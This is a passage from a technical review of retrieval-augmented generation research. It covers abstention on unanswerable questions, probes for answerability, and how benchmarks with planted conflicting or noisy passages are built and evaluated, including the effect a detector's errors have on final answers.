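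A second experiment avoids the problem by editing the text and keeping the question the same. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose text named the exact disease and made two versions of each text. One replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when given the family name than when given the shortened text. The difference for Qwen was 26.2 points, so it is affected after all.

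Wrong answers rose by only 5.1 points in this experiment, so about 12 of the 17.4 points were right answers. The questions probably made guessing easier, because the models tend to know facts that reference texts state outright. For facts where the text names only the family, the extra answers split about evenly between right and wrong.

Adding an instruction to abstain when the text names only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on family texts, but also by 14.0 points on texts that named neither the family nor the exact disease and by 9.1 points on texts that named the exact disease. The model's confidence was also a weak guide to whether its answers were right, as it was for the LLM judges of contradictions, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.72 on family texts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen did no better than the 7-billion one.

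Multiple-choice questions may overstate the practical harm because their options never include the disease family. When the models wrote their own answers to 120 questions, none gave the exact disease from a family text, and 17.5% to 45.0% of the answers named the family. Such an answer can be true but incomplete, as "hyperlipidemia" is for the lovastatin question.

### Comparing the answers with and without passages

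To detect a wrong passage, a system needs something outside the passage to compare it with, and the most readily available source is the generator's own memory. ConflictRAG uses it by comparing the model's answers with and without passages. Wang and colleagues report 81% accuracy, 84% precision and 77% recall on 100 cases. These figures imply that about half the cases were conflicts, and that the check missed about 12 of them and raised about seven false alarms. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be between about 72% and 88%.

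When the answers disagree, ConflictRAG follows the retrieved passages. This will often give the same answer as an ordinary system that never made the comparison. The two policies in Setiawan's study that use memory abstain instead. The next table shows the result of each choice, assuming the generator answers from the passages when it has them.

| Memory | Passages | Do the answers agree? | If the system abstains on disagreement | If it follows the passages |
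|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Right answer | Right answer |
| Wrong | Right | No | Loses a right answer | Right answer |
| Right | Wrong | No | Avoids an error | Wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | No | Avoids an error | Wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Yes | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |

None of the choices helps in the last row. A model whose training ended in 2008 would answer "Taipei 101" from memory, and the 2006 news report would agree. The comparison would therefore detect no conflict, and the system would return the outdated answer.

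Setiawan shows how many right answers the approach in the second row can lose. The comparison policy first applies the plain abstention instruction. If the model answers from the passages, the system also asks it to answer from memory. If the model declines to answer from memory or states a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the passage answer. Otherwise it abstains unless the two answers share enough words, with an F1 of at least 0.8. This cut answers to misleading sets from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded half of the right answers. The models' memories were wrong too often to be a useful check, and they contradicted good passages as well as bad ones.

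Counting shared words also creates false conflicts. "Adrian Smith" and "Adrian Smith of SOM" name the same architect, but their F1 is 0.67, so the system would abstain. The NLI policy avoids this by checking each passage against a sentence that contains the answer from memory, and abstaining if any passage contradicts it. With supportive passages, it lost 31.0% of the right answers. When two of the five passages were distracting, it lost 51.4% and the word comparison lost 55.7%, so most of its advantage disappeared. Ordinary search results resemble the degraded sets more than the supportive ones.

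A comparison with memory also doesn't help when the model declines to answer from memory. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini declined for 95% of questions, so the comparison rarely ran, and the share of misleading sets it answered fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The NLI policy fails when the model's memory and the misleading passage give the same wrong answer. Setiawan says this is why none of the answers the policy accepted on misleading sets was right with Llama on Natural Questions. A planted name chosen more or less at random should seldom match the model's mistake. But on the web, the same misconception can appear both in a retrieved page and in the model's training text, so shared errors are probably more common in real use than in this test.

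### When repeated answers agree on an error

Another common confidence check is to ask the generator the same question several times and treat the result as doubtful if the answers differ. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes how this check can fail because of retrieval. One test question asks which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. GPT-4o-mini answered "Ramesses II" all five times because it was reading the same wrong material each time.

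Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. It can also happen when the search repeatedly finds nothing and the model gives the same wrong answer from memory. To estimate how common lock-in is, Julka took six sets of test questions and counted the errors for which all five sampled answers had the same meaning. These made up 42% of the errors of a system that searches a knowledge graph and 59% of the errors of an ordinary embedding search. Both figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can be consistently wrong for other reasons, and some of the "errors" came from ambiguous test questions. Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, since on one question set 68% of the embedding system's errors were still unanimous after 20 samples.

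No method that looks only at disagreement can catch a unanimous error. Adding a sufficiency label to the model's confidence, as Joren and colleagues do, won't catch it either if the wrong passage looks sufficient. Julka therefore adds a check of the answer against the passages. An NLI model compares each of the *K* passages with the answer, and the risk score is

risk = (1 − (n_E − n_C) / K) / 2

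where *n*_E and *n*_C are the numbers of entailing and contradicting passages. If one of five passages entails the answer and two contradict it, the risk is (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. In the Osireion case the score was 1, the maximum, because the passages contradicted "Ramesses II". A third check, which asks whether the knowledge graph links the question to the answer, raised no alarm, since Ramesses II was part of the wrong neighbourhood that the search had found.

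Accepting an answer only when all three checks pass gave a precision of 91.9%, compared with 69.7% for accepting every answer. But the rule accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers, or 7.7%, and rejected about nine in ten correct answers. More than half of the accepted answers came from a single clinical question set, on which the system was already right 94.6% of the time. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers were right. The rule is too strict to run a question-answering service, although it could pick out a few answers that need less review. It still depends on the passages contradicting an error to catch it. In another of Julka's cases, the passages supported the wrong answer and all three checks passed it.

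### A direction for "unanswerable"

The checks so far use what the model writes. Slobodkin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's activations can contain information about whether a passage answers the question, even when this is not evident from the model's answer. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5's answers to the ordinary prompt had an F1 of 5.7, while a linear classifier using its activations from the same prompt reached 86.1. Across three models and three datasets, the classifier's F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. A classifier that used the first layer, before the model has combined the question with the passage, scored below 50 every time.

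Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, became worse at recognising unanswerable questions when this information was removed from its activations with a projection that leaves any linear classifier unable to recover it. Its F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. This information therefore affects what the model writes, even though the model often answers unanswerable questions anyway.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) replaced the trained classifier with a single direction. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with four question sets.

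**Candidate directions.** The model reads labelled examples, each consisting of a passage and a question, and the researchers record its activations *h* at every layer ℓ and at several positions *p* just before the answer begins. For each layer and position, they subtract the average for the *N* answerable examples from the average for the *M* unanswerable ones:

v_{ℓ,p} = (1/M) Σⱼ h_{ℓ,p}⁽ʲ⁾ − (1/N) Σᵢ h_{ℓ,p}⁽ⁱ⁾

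**Selection by steering.** They add each candidate to the model's activations while it reads *K* other examples, and measure how much more likely it becomes to start its reply with "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". If *p*ᵢ is that probability for example *i*, the score of a direction is its average log-odds:

ψ = (1/K) Σᵢ [log pᵢ − log(1 − pᵢ)]

A probability of 0.5 adds 0 to the score, and a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.2. The method selects the direction with the highest score. The selected direction usually came from a layer near the middle of the model.

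**Projection.** For a new question and passage, the detector takes the activations *h** at the chosen layer and position and computes their dot product with the winning direction, scaled to length 1:

φ = h* · v̂*

Inputs with φ above a threshold count as unanswerable. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises √((1 − recall)² + (false-positive rate)²) on validation data. This quantity is the detector's distance from perfect performance.

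Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) for unanswerable examples and (0, 1) for answerable ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project onto this direction at 5.8 and 0.8, and a threshold halfway between them is 3.3. A new input at (2, 3) scores 3.6, so the detector flags it as unanswerable.

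On the dataset used to find the direction, its F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions averaged 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A logistic-regression classifier in the style of Slobodkin and colleagues did slightly better, at 86.5% and 87.8%. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's errors and attributed 26 of them to wrong labels in the datasets.

The steering experiments raise a doubt about what the direction represents. Adding enough of it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Since the researchers chose the direction for how well it produced the word "unanswerable", it may partly measure how inclined the model is to abstain. This matters for a detector only when the model's inclination is wrong, which is when a detector is needed.

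### How far the probes transfer

Developers will rarely have labelled data that match the documents in use, so performance on unfamiliar data matters more than the scores above. When Lavi and colleagues tested each detector on a dataset that was not used to build it, recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 30.2 points for the classifier and 7.4 points for the direction.

This comparison overstates the direction's lead, because a detector that flags fewer cases on the new data loses recall but raises fewer false alarms. On F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, the direction beat the classifier by 1.8 to 11.9 points on three of the datasets and lost by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue, the multi-step dataset.

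In the two-number example, suppose a new document collection raises every projection by 3. The averages become 8.8 and 3.8, so the old threshold of 3.3 flags almost everything, even though the direction separates the two groups as well as before. Lavi and colleagues saw this pattern and reset the threshold using validation data from each new dataset. This improved results by 2.7 to 23.7 points, depending on the dataset, and left them 2.6 points below those of directions from the same dataset. Resetting the threshold requires labelled examples from the new collection, and the researchers had 800 per dataset. They did not reset the classifier's threshold, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's drop in performance also came from a misplaced threshold.

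An October 2026 study suggests that much of it may. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on six newer models and measured transfer with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They grouped the datasets by why the questions have no answer. The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier that uses only which words occur in the text and gives rare words more weight.

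| Why there is no answer | Datasets | Probe trained on one, tested on the other | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maths problem lacks a needed quantity | SUM, UMWP | 0.77–0.97 | 0.24 on SUM |
| The passage lacks the answer | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 | 0.48 on MuSiQue |
| Nobody knows the answer | SelfAware, KUQ | 0.66–0.81 after removing word cues | 0.94 on each |

The middle row is the relevant one for RAG, and in it the probes kept most of their ability to rank cases. Vocabulary cannot explain the result on MuSiQue, where each question appears both with a complete set of paragraphs and with one paragraph replaced.

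The last row shows how a test set can make a probe look better than it is. The answerable questions in SelfAware and KUQ come from existing trivia collections, while the unanswerable ones were written separately in a more speculative style ("Did we invent math or discover it?"). The words-only classifier trained on one set scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. Lavi and colleagues cited F1 scores of 71.3% to 78.7% on SelfAware, after recalibration, as evidence that their direction extends beyond passages. Some of that success may come from the difference in style. On CREPE, whose questions rest on false assumptions, the direction reached only 59.1% to 61.9%.

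Transfer between reasons for unanswerability was unreliable. Between the maths sets and MuSiQue, AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, depending on the model and the direction of transfer. Kamiński and colleagues could not settle whether models represent questions with no known answer separately from questions the text doesn't answer, because their results changed with the layer and with their controls for vocabulary.

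Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for a more general signal inside Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 131,000. Each feature is meant to represent one recognisable idea. If a feature represented "this is answerable", it should work on any dataset. The best single features reached about 0.8 accuracy on SQuAD, the dataset used to find them, while an ordinary linear probe reached about 0.9.

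Both methods were inconsistent on other data, doing well on equations with an undefined variable but badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Useful features existed for those datasets, but a search on SQuAD didn't find them.

One of the tests measures self-answerability, which is whether the model can answer from its own knowledge. TCR also tries to estimate this. Each question asks for the age of a person mentioned in a short article that never gives it. The label is "answerable" if the person is a celebrity such as Gerard Butler and "unanswerable" if the name is invented. The SQuAD probe's poor result on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects whether a passage contains the answer.

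Finally, Kamiński and colleagues used a probe as a gate that replaces the model's answer with an abstention when the probe's score is high. They tested the gate on each of four datasets after training it on the other three. Across four models, correct behaviour (a right answer or a justified abstention) rose from 32–43% without a gate to 52–61% with one. A one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58–66%.

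The problem was again the threshold. For the two models analysed in detail, the gate abstained on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, although the probe still ranked cases better than chance within most datasets. A developer with labelled questions from the system's own documents could set a better threshold, but the instruction needs no labels and works with models whose activations the developer cannot access.

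## How test sets with controlled noise are built

A developer needs labelled cases to set a detector's threshold and count its mistakes. Real search results have no labels, and an expert needs a long time to work out whether ten web pages disagree. Most researchers therefore build controlled noisy-retrieval benchmarks by taking questions with known answers and adding conflicting or irrelevant passages themselves, so they know the right labels from the start. But adding these faults often leaves traces in the text, and a detector can earn a high score by recognising the traces.

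### Six recipes

The table applies each recipe to the encyclopedia passage about the Burj Khalifa.

| Recipe | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| Swap the answer | "Shanghai Tower in Dubai, 828 metres high, has been the tallest building in the world since 2010." |
| Negate the statement | "The Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world." |
| Write a false supporting passage | A new paragraph by a language model on how Shanghai Tower became the tallest building |
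| Substitute a near miss | "Mount Everest is the tallest mountain in the world." |
| Add random passages | The definition of a building society |
| Vary the noise share | Seven true passages and three faulty ones, then five and five, and so on |

The swapped sentence is also wrong because Shanghai Tower isn't in Dubai. A model that knows this can reject the sentence without reading any other passage. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) even gave GPT-4 a sample output that begins "Lyon, known for its famous landmarks like the Eiffel Tower". Swaps of well-known facts therefore inflate the scores of detectors that rely on the generator's memory. They also inflate the scores of any detector that treats near-identical wording as a sign of conflict.

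Swapping the answer in a passage for another name creates no conflict if both names refer to the same thing. For example, the Burj Khalifa was called "Burj Dubai" during construction. Park and Lee try to exclude such aliases by accepting a new name only if its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or less with that of the true answer. But cosine similarity measures how alike two names are, not whether they refer to the same thing, so an alias with quite different wording can pass. The limit may also reject the name of a different building, such as Petronas Tower 2 for Petronas Tower 1, although real documents could easily confuse the two.

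Creating conflicts by negating sentences inflates the scores of detectors that react to the word "not". It also models real disagreement poorly, since the Wikipedia edits that Banerjee and Usbeck classified rarely added or removed a negation. And a negated sentence doesn't name a different building, so the generator has no wrong answer to copy.

Researchers can avoid reusing the wording of true passages by choosing a wrong answer and having a language model write a paragraph that supports it. If the true passages come from Wikipedia, a detector can then succeed by telling human writing from model writing. Wu, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, also ran an NLI model on the passages and kept only those it gave a probability of at least 0.8 of entailing their answer. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes passages that are hard for an NLI model, so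 an NLI detector will probably do better on this set than on ordinary text.

GenADV, Park and Lee's method for generating near misses, starts from a sentence that answers the question. A language model replaces the names in it with similar ones and expands the result into a passage. For example, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Physics" became "Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal". Park and Lee skip sentences with only one name, because replacing it would probably create a conflict with the original. They also discard a new sentence if it contains the answer or has a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with the original. That limit removes the closest near misses, which makes the test easier for detectors that use cosine similarity. The change of subject makes it easier for relevance classifiers that match names, as CRAG's evaluator seems to.

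Zhang and colleagues use a harder near miss, a paragraph from the same Wikipedia page as the correct passage. GPT-4 checks that the paragraph is accurate and doesn't reveal the answer. A classifier that matches names would accept most of these paragraphs.

Random passages usually come from pages that belong to other questions. They make every relevance detector, including cosine similarity, look more accurate than it is, because almost nothing in them matches the question.

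Zhang and colleagues vary the noise share by changing how many of ten passages are faulty. The true passages are all rewrites of a single original, so at a noise share of 30%, seven passages give the same right answer. This favors any method that trusts the most frequent answer, whereas in a real search the right answer may appear only once.

### Three sets from 2024

Park and Lee built unanswerable, adversarial and conflicting sets from four question collections, using the top five Wikipedia passages for each question. The unanswerable set consists of the questions whose passages all lack the answer string. For the adversarial set, they inserted one GenADV passage at a random position, and for the conflicting set, one false supporting passage. The prompts told models to reply "unanswerable" or "conflict" where appropriate. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

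| Model | Recognised that the answer was missing | Still did so after a near miss was added | Reported the planted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.4% | 83.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.8% | 69.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.4% | 68.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.1% | 84.6% | 11.5% |

The middle column covers only the cases the model recognised at first. Adding a random passage did less damage, and the models kept 75% to 94% of those verdicts.

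Gemma led on missing answers partly because it often replied "unanswerable", which it also did for 28.6% of the questions whose passages contained the answer. When models answered an unanswerable question, they were nearly always wrong. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer to 53.9% of the unanswerable questions and a right one to 2.0%.

Ordinary search results could also distract the models. When Park and Lee added the sixth-ranked passage instead of a planted one, it hurt performance more than a random passage did for five of seven models on Natural Questions.

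These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, but the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues showed that the problem with missing answers persisted.

### Contradictions in one, two or three documents

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* tested whether a model can check a whole set of documents in one call, a role the researchers call context validator. Starting from documents in HotpotQA, they used Claude 3 Sonnet to plant three types of contradiction:

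- **Self-contradiction:** the model picks a sentence, reverses it and writes a paragraph that continues from the reversed sentence. The researchers add the paragraph to the same document.
- **Pair contradiction:** the new paragraph becomes a separate document.
- **Conditional contradiction:** the model writes three documents that conflict only when read together.

Of the 1,867 test cases, 700 had no contradiction, 491 had a self-contradiction, 356 a pair contradiction and 320 a conditional one. Four models answered yes or no, with or without an instruction to think step by step.

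| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Pair contradictions found | Self-contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, plain | 90% | 30% | 57% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 95% | 57% | 83% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, plain | 91% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 95% | 34% | 64% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 92% | 54% | 89% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 99% | 20% | 49% | 3% |
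| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 81% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 70% | 30% | 39% | 23% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both Claude models and Llama 8B but made Llama 70B much worse. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the plain prompt, but with step-by-step reasoning Llama 8B found more contradictions than Llama 70B. A developer therefore can't choose a prompt without testing it on the model they plan to use.

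The precision figures are high partly because 62.5% of the cases contain a contradiction. A detector that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 62.5% and an F1 of 76.9%. Only two of the eight combinations beat that accuracy, and none beat that F1. The best was Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, at 71.0%. The best accuracy in naming the type of contradiction was 40.1%, below the roughly 42% that always answering "self-contradiction" would score.

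The position of the documents affected accuracy for some prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet with the plain prompt was 18.8 points more accurate when the conflicting documents were far apart, but step-by-step reasoning cut this difference to 0.7 points.

The labels for conditional contradictions are doubtful. Two annotators reviewed 40 of these cases and found a contradiction in only 17. The researchers take this as evidence that the contradictions are subtle. But in their printed example, the first two documents are identical descriptions of a painter, and the third says that he devotes his life to a single pursuit, so all three can be true. Judging from the overall recall figures, Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning and Llama 70B with the plain prompt each found about 45% of the conditional contradictions. If only about 43% of the cases are real contradictions, some of the apparent misses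 are correct answers.

The other two types have better labels. The annotators marked 84 of 100 examples as contradictory, and the researchers found real contradictions in the other 16. One of these contradictions is about whether a basketball player entered a list of top scorers on a particular day.

### Mixing different kinds of noise

Magic Mushroom (2025) and NoiserBench (Wu et al., 2024) both insert several kinds of noise but use different names for them. In Magic Mushroom, "distracting" noise is a passage with a wrong answer, which creates a conflict between passages.

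| Fault | Magic Mushroom | NoiserBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer | Distracting | Counterfactual |
| On topic but lacks the answer | Inconsequential | Supportive |
| Off topic | Irrelevant | Semantic |
| Wrong side facts, little content or broken formatting | Low quality | – |
| Contains links or code | – | Datatype |
| Random words | – | Illegal sentence |
| Spelling mistakes | – | Orthographic |
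| The question has a false premise | – | Prior |

Magic Mushroom contains 7,468 single-step and 3,925 multi-step questions. Each question has ten true passages, ten distracting ones and seven of each other type, so researchers can choose the mixture. The table shows answer scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B on single-step questions as the share of noisy passages rises. The SKR method asks the model whether it needs more information and retrieves passages only if it does.

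| Method | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.1 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| CRAG | 70.9 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 37.3 | 21.7 |
| SKR | 41.5 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

Zhang and colleagues describe a collapse once the noise share passes 50%, but that threshold probably depends on how they mix the noise. Distracting passages make up about a third of it, so at a 50% share the model receives five passages with the right answer and one or two with a wrong one. Wrong answers outnumber right ones only when the noise share passes about 75%. A search that returns one right passage and two wrong ones could fail at a much lower noise share.

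Distracting passages did the most harm and irrelevant ones the least. The paper's example of harm from distracting passages shows almost no effect, since SKR scored 41.5 with no noise and 40.6 when 10% of the passages were distracting.

The mixture of passages can also change which method is best. Zhang and colleagues defined four scenarios, two of which have 30% true passages. In one of these, with 30% distracting passages, CRAG beat ordinary RAG by 54.8 to 46.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the other, with 10% distracting passages and more irrelevant and low-quality ones, ordinary RAG beat CRAG by 75.2 to 65.1. Testing on a single fixed mixture could therefore lead to choosing the wrong method for a given system.

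Wu and colleagues added one type of noise at a time to a passage with the right answer. For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy fell by 41.0 points with counterfactual noise, 2.6 with spelling mistakes and 1.2 with on-topic passages that lacked the answer. It rose by 2.2 points with off-topic passages and 3.3 with random words. Wu and colleagues call the last two types, and passages with links or code, "beneficial noise".

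They suggest that beneficial noise makes a model's reasoning clearer, but the evidence is weak. In samples of 100 answers per dataset, they judged the reasoning clearer with the noise in 37 cases and without it in 31. The effect of adding random words to a prompt is curious, but studying it doesn't help anyone test a relevance detector.

NoiserBench's multiple-choice format probably makes some noise look less harmful than it is. Each question offers the right answer, two planted wrong answers and "Uncertain". The Merdeka passage could lead a model to answer "Merdeka 118", but the model can't choose that answer if it isn't among the options. This may be one reason on-topic passages did so little harm here, while the hard distractors of Amiraz and colleagues did much more.

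### Sets closer to real search results

CONFLICTS, a dataset by Cattan and colleagues, uses real Google results in which people label the conflicts, so it avoids the traces that planted conflicts leave. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query separately and then discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets were too short to label. The snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" mentioned 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look like conflicting answers. The full articles showed that the dates refer to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. The dataset therefore includes a longer extract from each page, up to 512 word-pieces. A detector that reads only short chunks could still mistake such differences for a conflict.

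Annotators could also consult a model's answer based on each search result, which made the work faster but may have biased some labels towards the model's reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model Cattan and colleagues tested, predicted the conflict type correctly for 65.3% of the queries.

CONFLICTS has too few cases of misinformation to test whether a detector can find it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap with RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three web documents support each answer. The researchers then add up to two documents in which they replaced the answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. For example, if the question is when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is correct for the basketball player, 1956 is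 correct for a professor of the same name, and 1998 is a wrong answer the researchers inserted.

This design is harder to exploit than most. A detector can't treat every disagreement as an error, and it can't rely on the most frequent answer, because a valid answer may have only one supporting document. The planted documents still have the weaknesses of any swap.

The best system gave exactly the right set of answers for 34.4% of the questions, compared with 32.6% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. An answer that omits one of three valid birth years counts as wrong, so these scores don't measure how often a model accepted a false document. A separate test on 200 questions with two valid answers each does measure this. When the researchers added more false documents, the ordinary prompt's score fell by 46%.

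### Checking the labels

For ConflictRAG, Wang and colleagues built NQ-Conflict by having GPT-4o insert conflicts into material from Natural Questions. It has 150 factual conflicts, 125 temporal conflicts, 100 conflicts of opinion and 125 cases without a conflict. People checked 100 cases and found that GPT-4o had inserted the conflict successfully in 91% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

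If 9% of the planted conflicts aren't conflicts, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 91%. ConflictRAG's recall was 85.6%, so more than half of its apparent misses could be label errors.

Wang and colleagues warn that planting conflicts may leave artefacts, and they base their main conclusions on two other sets that they describe as naturally occurring. One is ConflictQA, but Park and Lee took their recipe for planting conflicts from the paper that introduced it. The other, AmbigQA, is a better check, and the detector did slightly worse on it.

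Researchers often find label errors by examining a detector's mistakes. Lavi and colleagues did this with their answerability detector and found 26 wrong labels among the 100 mistakes they examined. If the detector makes a mistake on about one case in six, these label errors affect about 4% of the test set, not 26%. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses wrong labels that the detector agreed with.

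Another approach is to check every document before using it. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented companies. No model could have learned the answers in training, so a detector can't rely on memory. An LLM judge passes or fails each planted document and gives a one-sentence reason.

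| Document type | Conditions for a pass |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | The answer differs from the true one, and a reader who doesn't know the truth would find it plausible |
| Outdated | The answer differs from the current one, and the text has no label such as "archived" or "outdated" |
| Noise | The document is about a different topic and doesn't contain or clearly imply the answer |

The researchers regenerate documents that fail, check them again and inspect the remaining failures by hand. In the running example, the Shanghai blog would pass as misinformation and the Taipei report as an outdated document. The Merdeka passage is difficult because it lacks the answer but is on the same topic, and a strict judge would reject it as noise.

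The rubric is applied to one document at a time, so it doesn't reveal differences between the correct documents and the planted ones. Li and colleagues found one in their larger version, which has ten documents per question. At least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents and 441 of the 1,136 misinformation documents state their own date in the text, but none of the 568 correct documents do. A detector that flagged every document with such a date would catch at least 54% of the outdated and misinformation documents without rejecting any correct ones. The misinformation documents also contain deliberate hedges such as "pretty sure" and "last I heard", which a detector could learn to recognise.

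### What a test set should report

- **The share of faults**, separately for each type. Readers also need the score of a detector that always gives the same answer.
- **The overlap in wording** between the passages in faulty cases and in sound ones. A classifier that sees only which words occur should do no better than guessing.
- **The source of the passages.** If people wrote the true passages and a model wrote the false ones, a detector may be recognising the writer. Having the same model rewrite both kinds reduces this risk.
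- **The human checks**, including how many cases people reviewed, how the researchers chose them, how often reviewers agreed and how many cases they rejected. The sample should include sound cases, since annotators who see only planted faults can't reveal false alarms.
- **The result on a held-out set by other authors**, with the detector and its threshold fixed beforehand. Frias's failed repairs for cosine similarity show why this matters.

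## From detector errors to wrong answers

An F1 score doesn't measure how many wrong answers a detector prevents. A missed conflict does no harm if the generator ignores the bad passage, and a false alarm does no harm if the generator still answers correctly after the warning. The effect on answers depends on the detector's error rates, how often retrieval goes wrong, and how the generator behaves in each case.

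### The added error rate

Ye and colleagues combine these quantities in one formula for a system that answers normally unless the detector raises an alarm, and then switches to a special prompt. The formula doesn't fit TCR itself, which puts its scores into every prompt, but it fits most of the other detectors. The example values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Share of questions with faulty passages | 0.3 |
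| α | Share of faults that the detector misses | 0.2 |
| γ | Share of sound cases that set off a false alarm | 0.1 |
| ε | Share of wrong answers with sound passages and no alarm | 0.2 |
| β | Share of wrong answers after an alarm | 0.3 |
| ζ | Share of wrong answers after a missed fault | 0.6 |

Every question falls into one of four cases, and multiplying each case's share by its error rate gives the wrong answers it contributes.

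| Case | Share of questions | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound passages, no alarm | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| Sound passages, false alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.021 |
| Faulty passages, alarm | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.072 |
| Faulty passages, no alarm | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.036 |

The total is 0.255. Subtracting the 0.2 that the generator would get wrong anyway leaves an added error of 0.055. In symbols, the added error is

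Δ = (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε) + ρ[(1 − α)β + αζ − ε]

Having no detector is equivalent to missing everything and never raising a false alarm, so α = 1 and γ = 0. The formula then becomes ρ(ζ − ε) = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The detector therefore lowers the result by 0.065, which is 6.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

Ye and colleagues also give an upper bound, ρα + β[ρ(1 − α) + (1 − ρ)γ], which is 0.153 here. That is higher than the 0.12 without a detector, so the bound can't show that this detector helps. The bound is loose because it assumes that every missed fault produces a wrong answer and that the generator never errs on sound passages.

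They conclude that a low miss rate matters most when false alarms are rare and the special prompt brings the error rate back to its normal level. The exact formula supports this, since it reduces to ρα(ζ − ε) when β = ε. But in the example, where β is a little above ε, the faults that the detector catches add 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024 to the error rate, as much as the ones it misses (0.06 × 0.4). Improving what the generator does after an alarm can therefore reduce errors as much as improving the detector.

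To find the break-even point, subtract the added error with the detector from the added error without it:

saving = ρ(1 − α)(ζ − β) − (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε)

Each true alarm lowers the expected number of wrong answers by ζ − β, and each false alarm raises it by β − ε. The detector therefore helps if its precision is above (β − ε) / (ζ − ε), which is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25% in the example. Its actual precision is 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%. If faulty passages became rarer and nothing else changed, precision would fall to 25% when 4% of questions had them. Below 4%, the detector would cause more wrong answers than it prevented.

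### A false alarm can cost more than a true one

The formula uses the same β after true and false alarms, which is doubtful. After a true alarm the generator has a real fault to work around, but after a false alarm the special prompt makes it question sound passages.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, measured both cases. Their method, context-driven decomposition (CDD), prompts a model to state the answer the passages imply and the answer it would give on its own, compare the two, isolate the claim behind any disagreement, and then decide on an answer. They ran it on 2,250 questions, once with the original passages and once with passages that a language model had altered.

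| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9% right | 63.0% right |
| CDD on every question | 67.2% right | 78.1% right |

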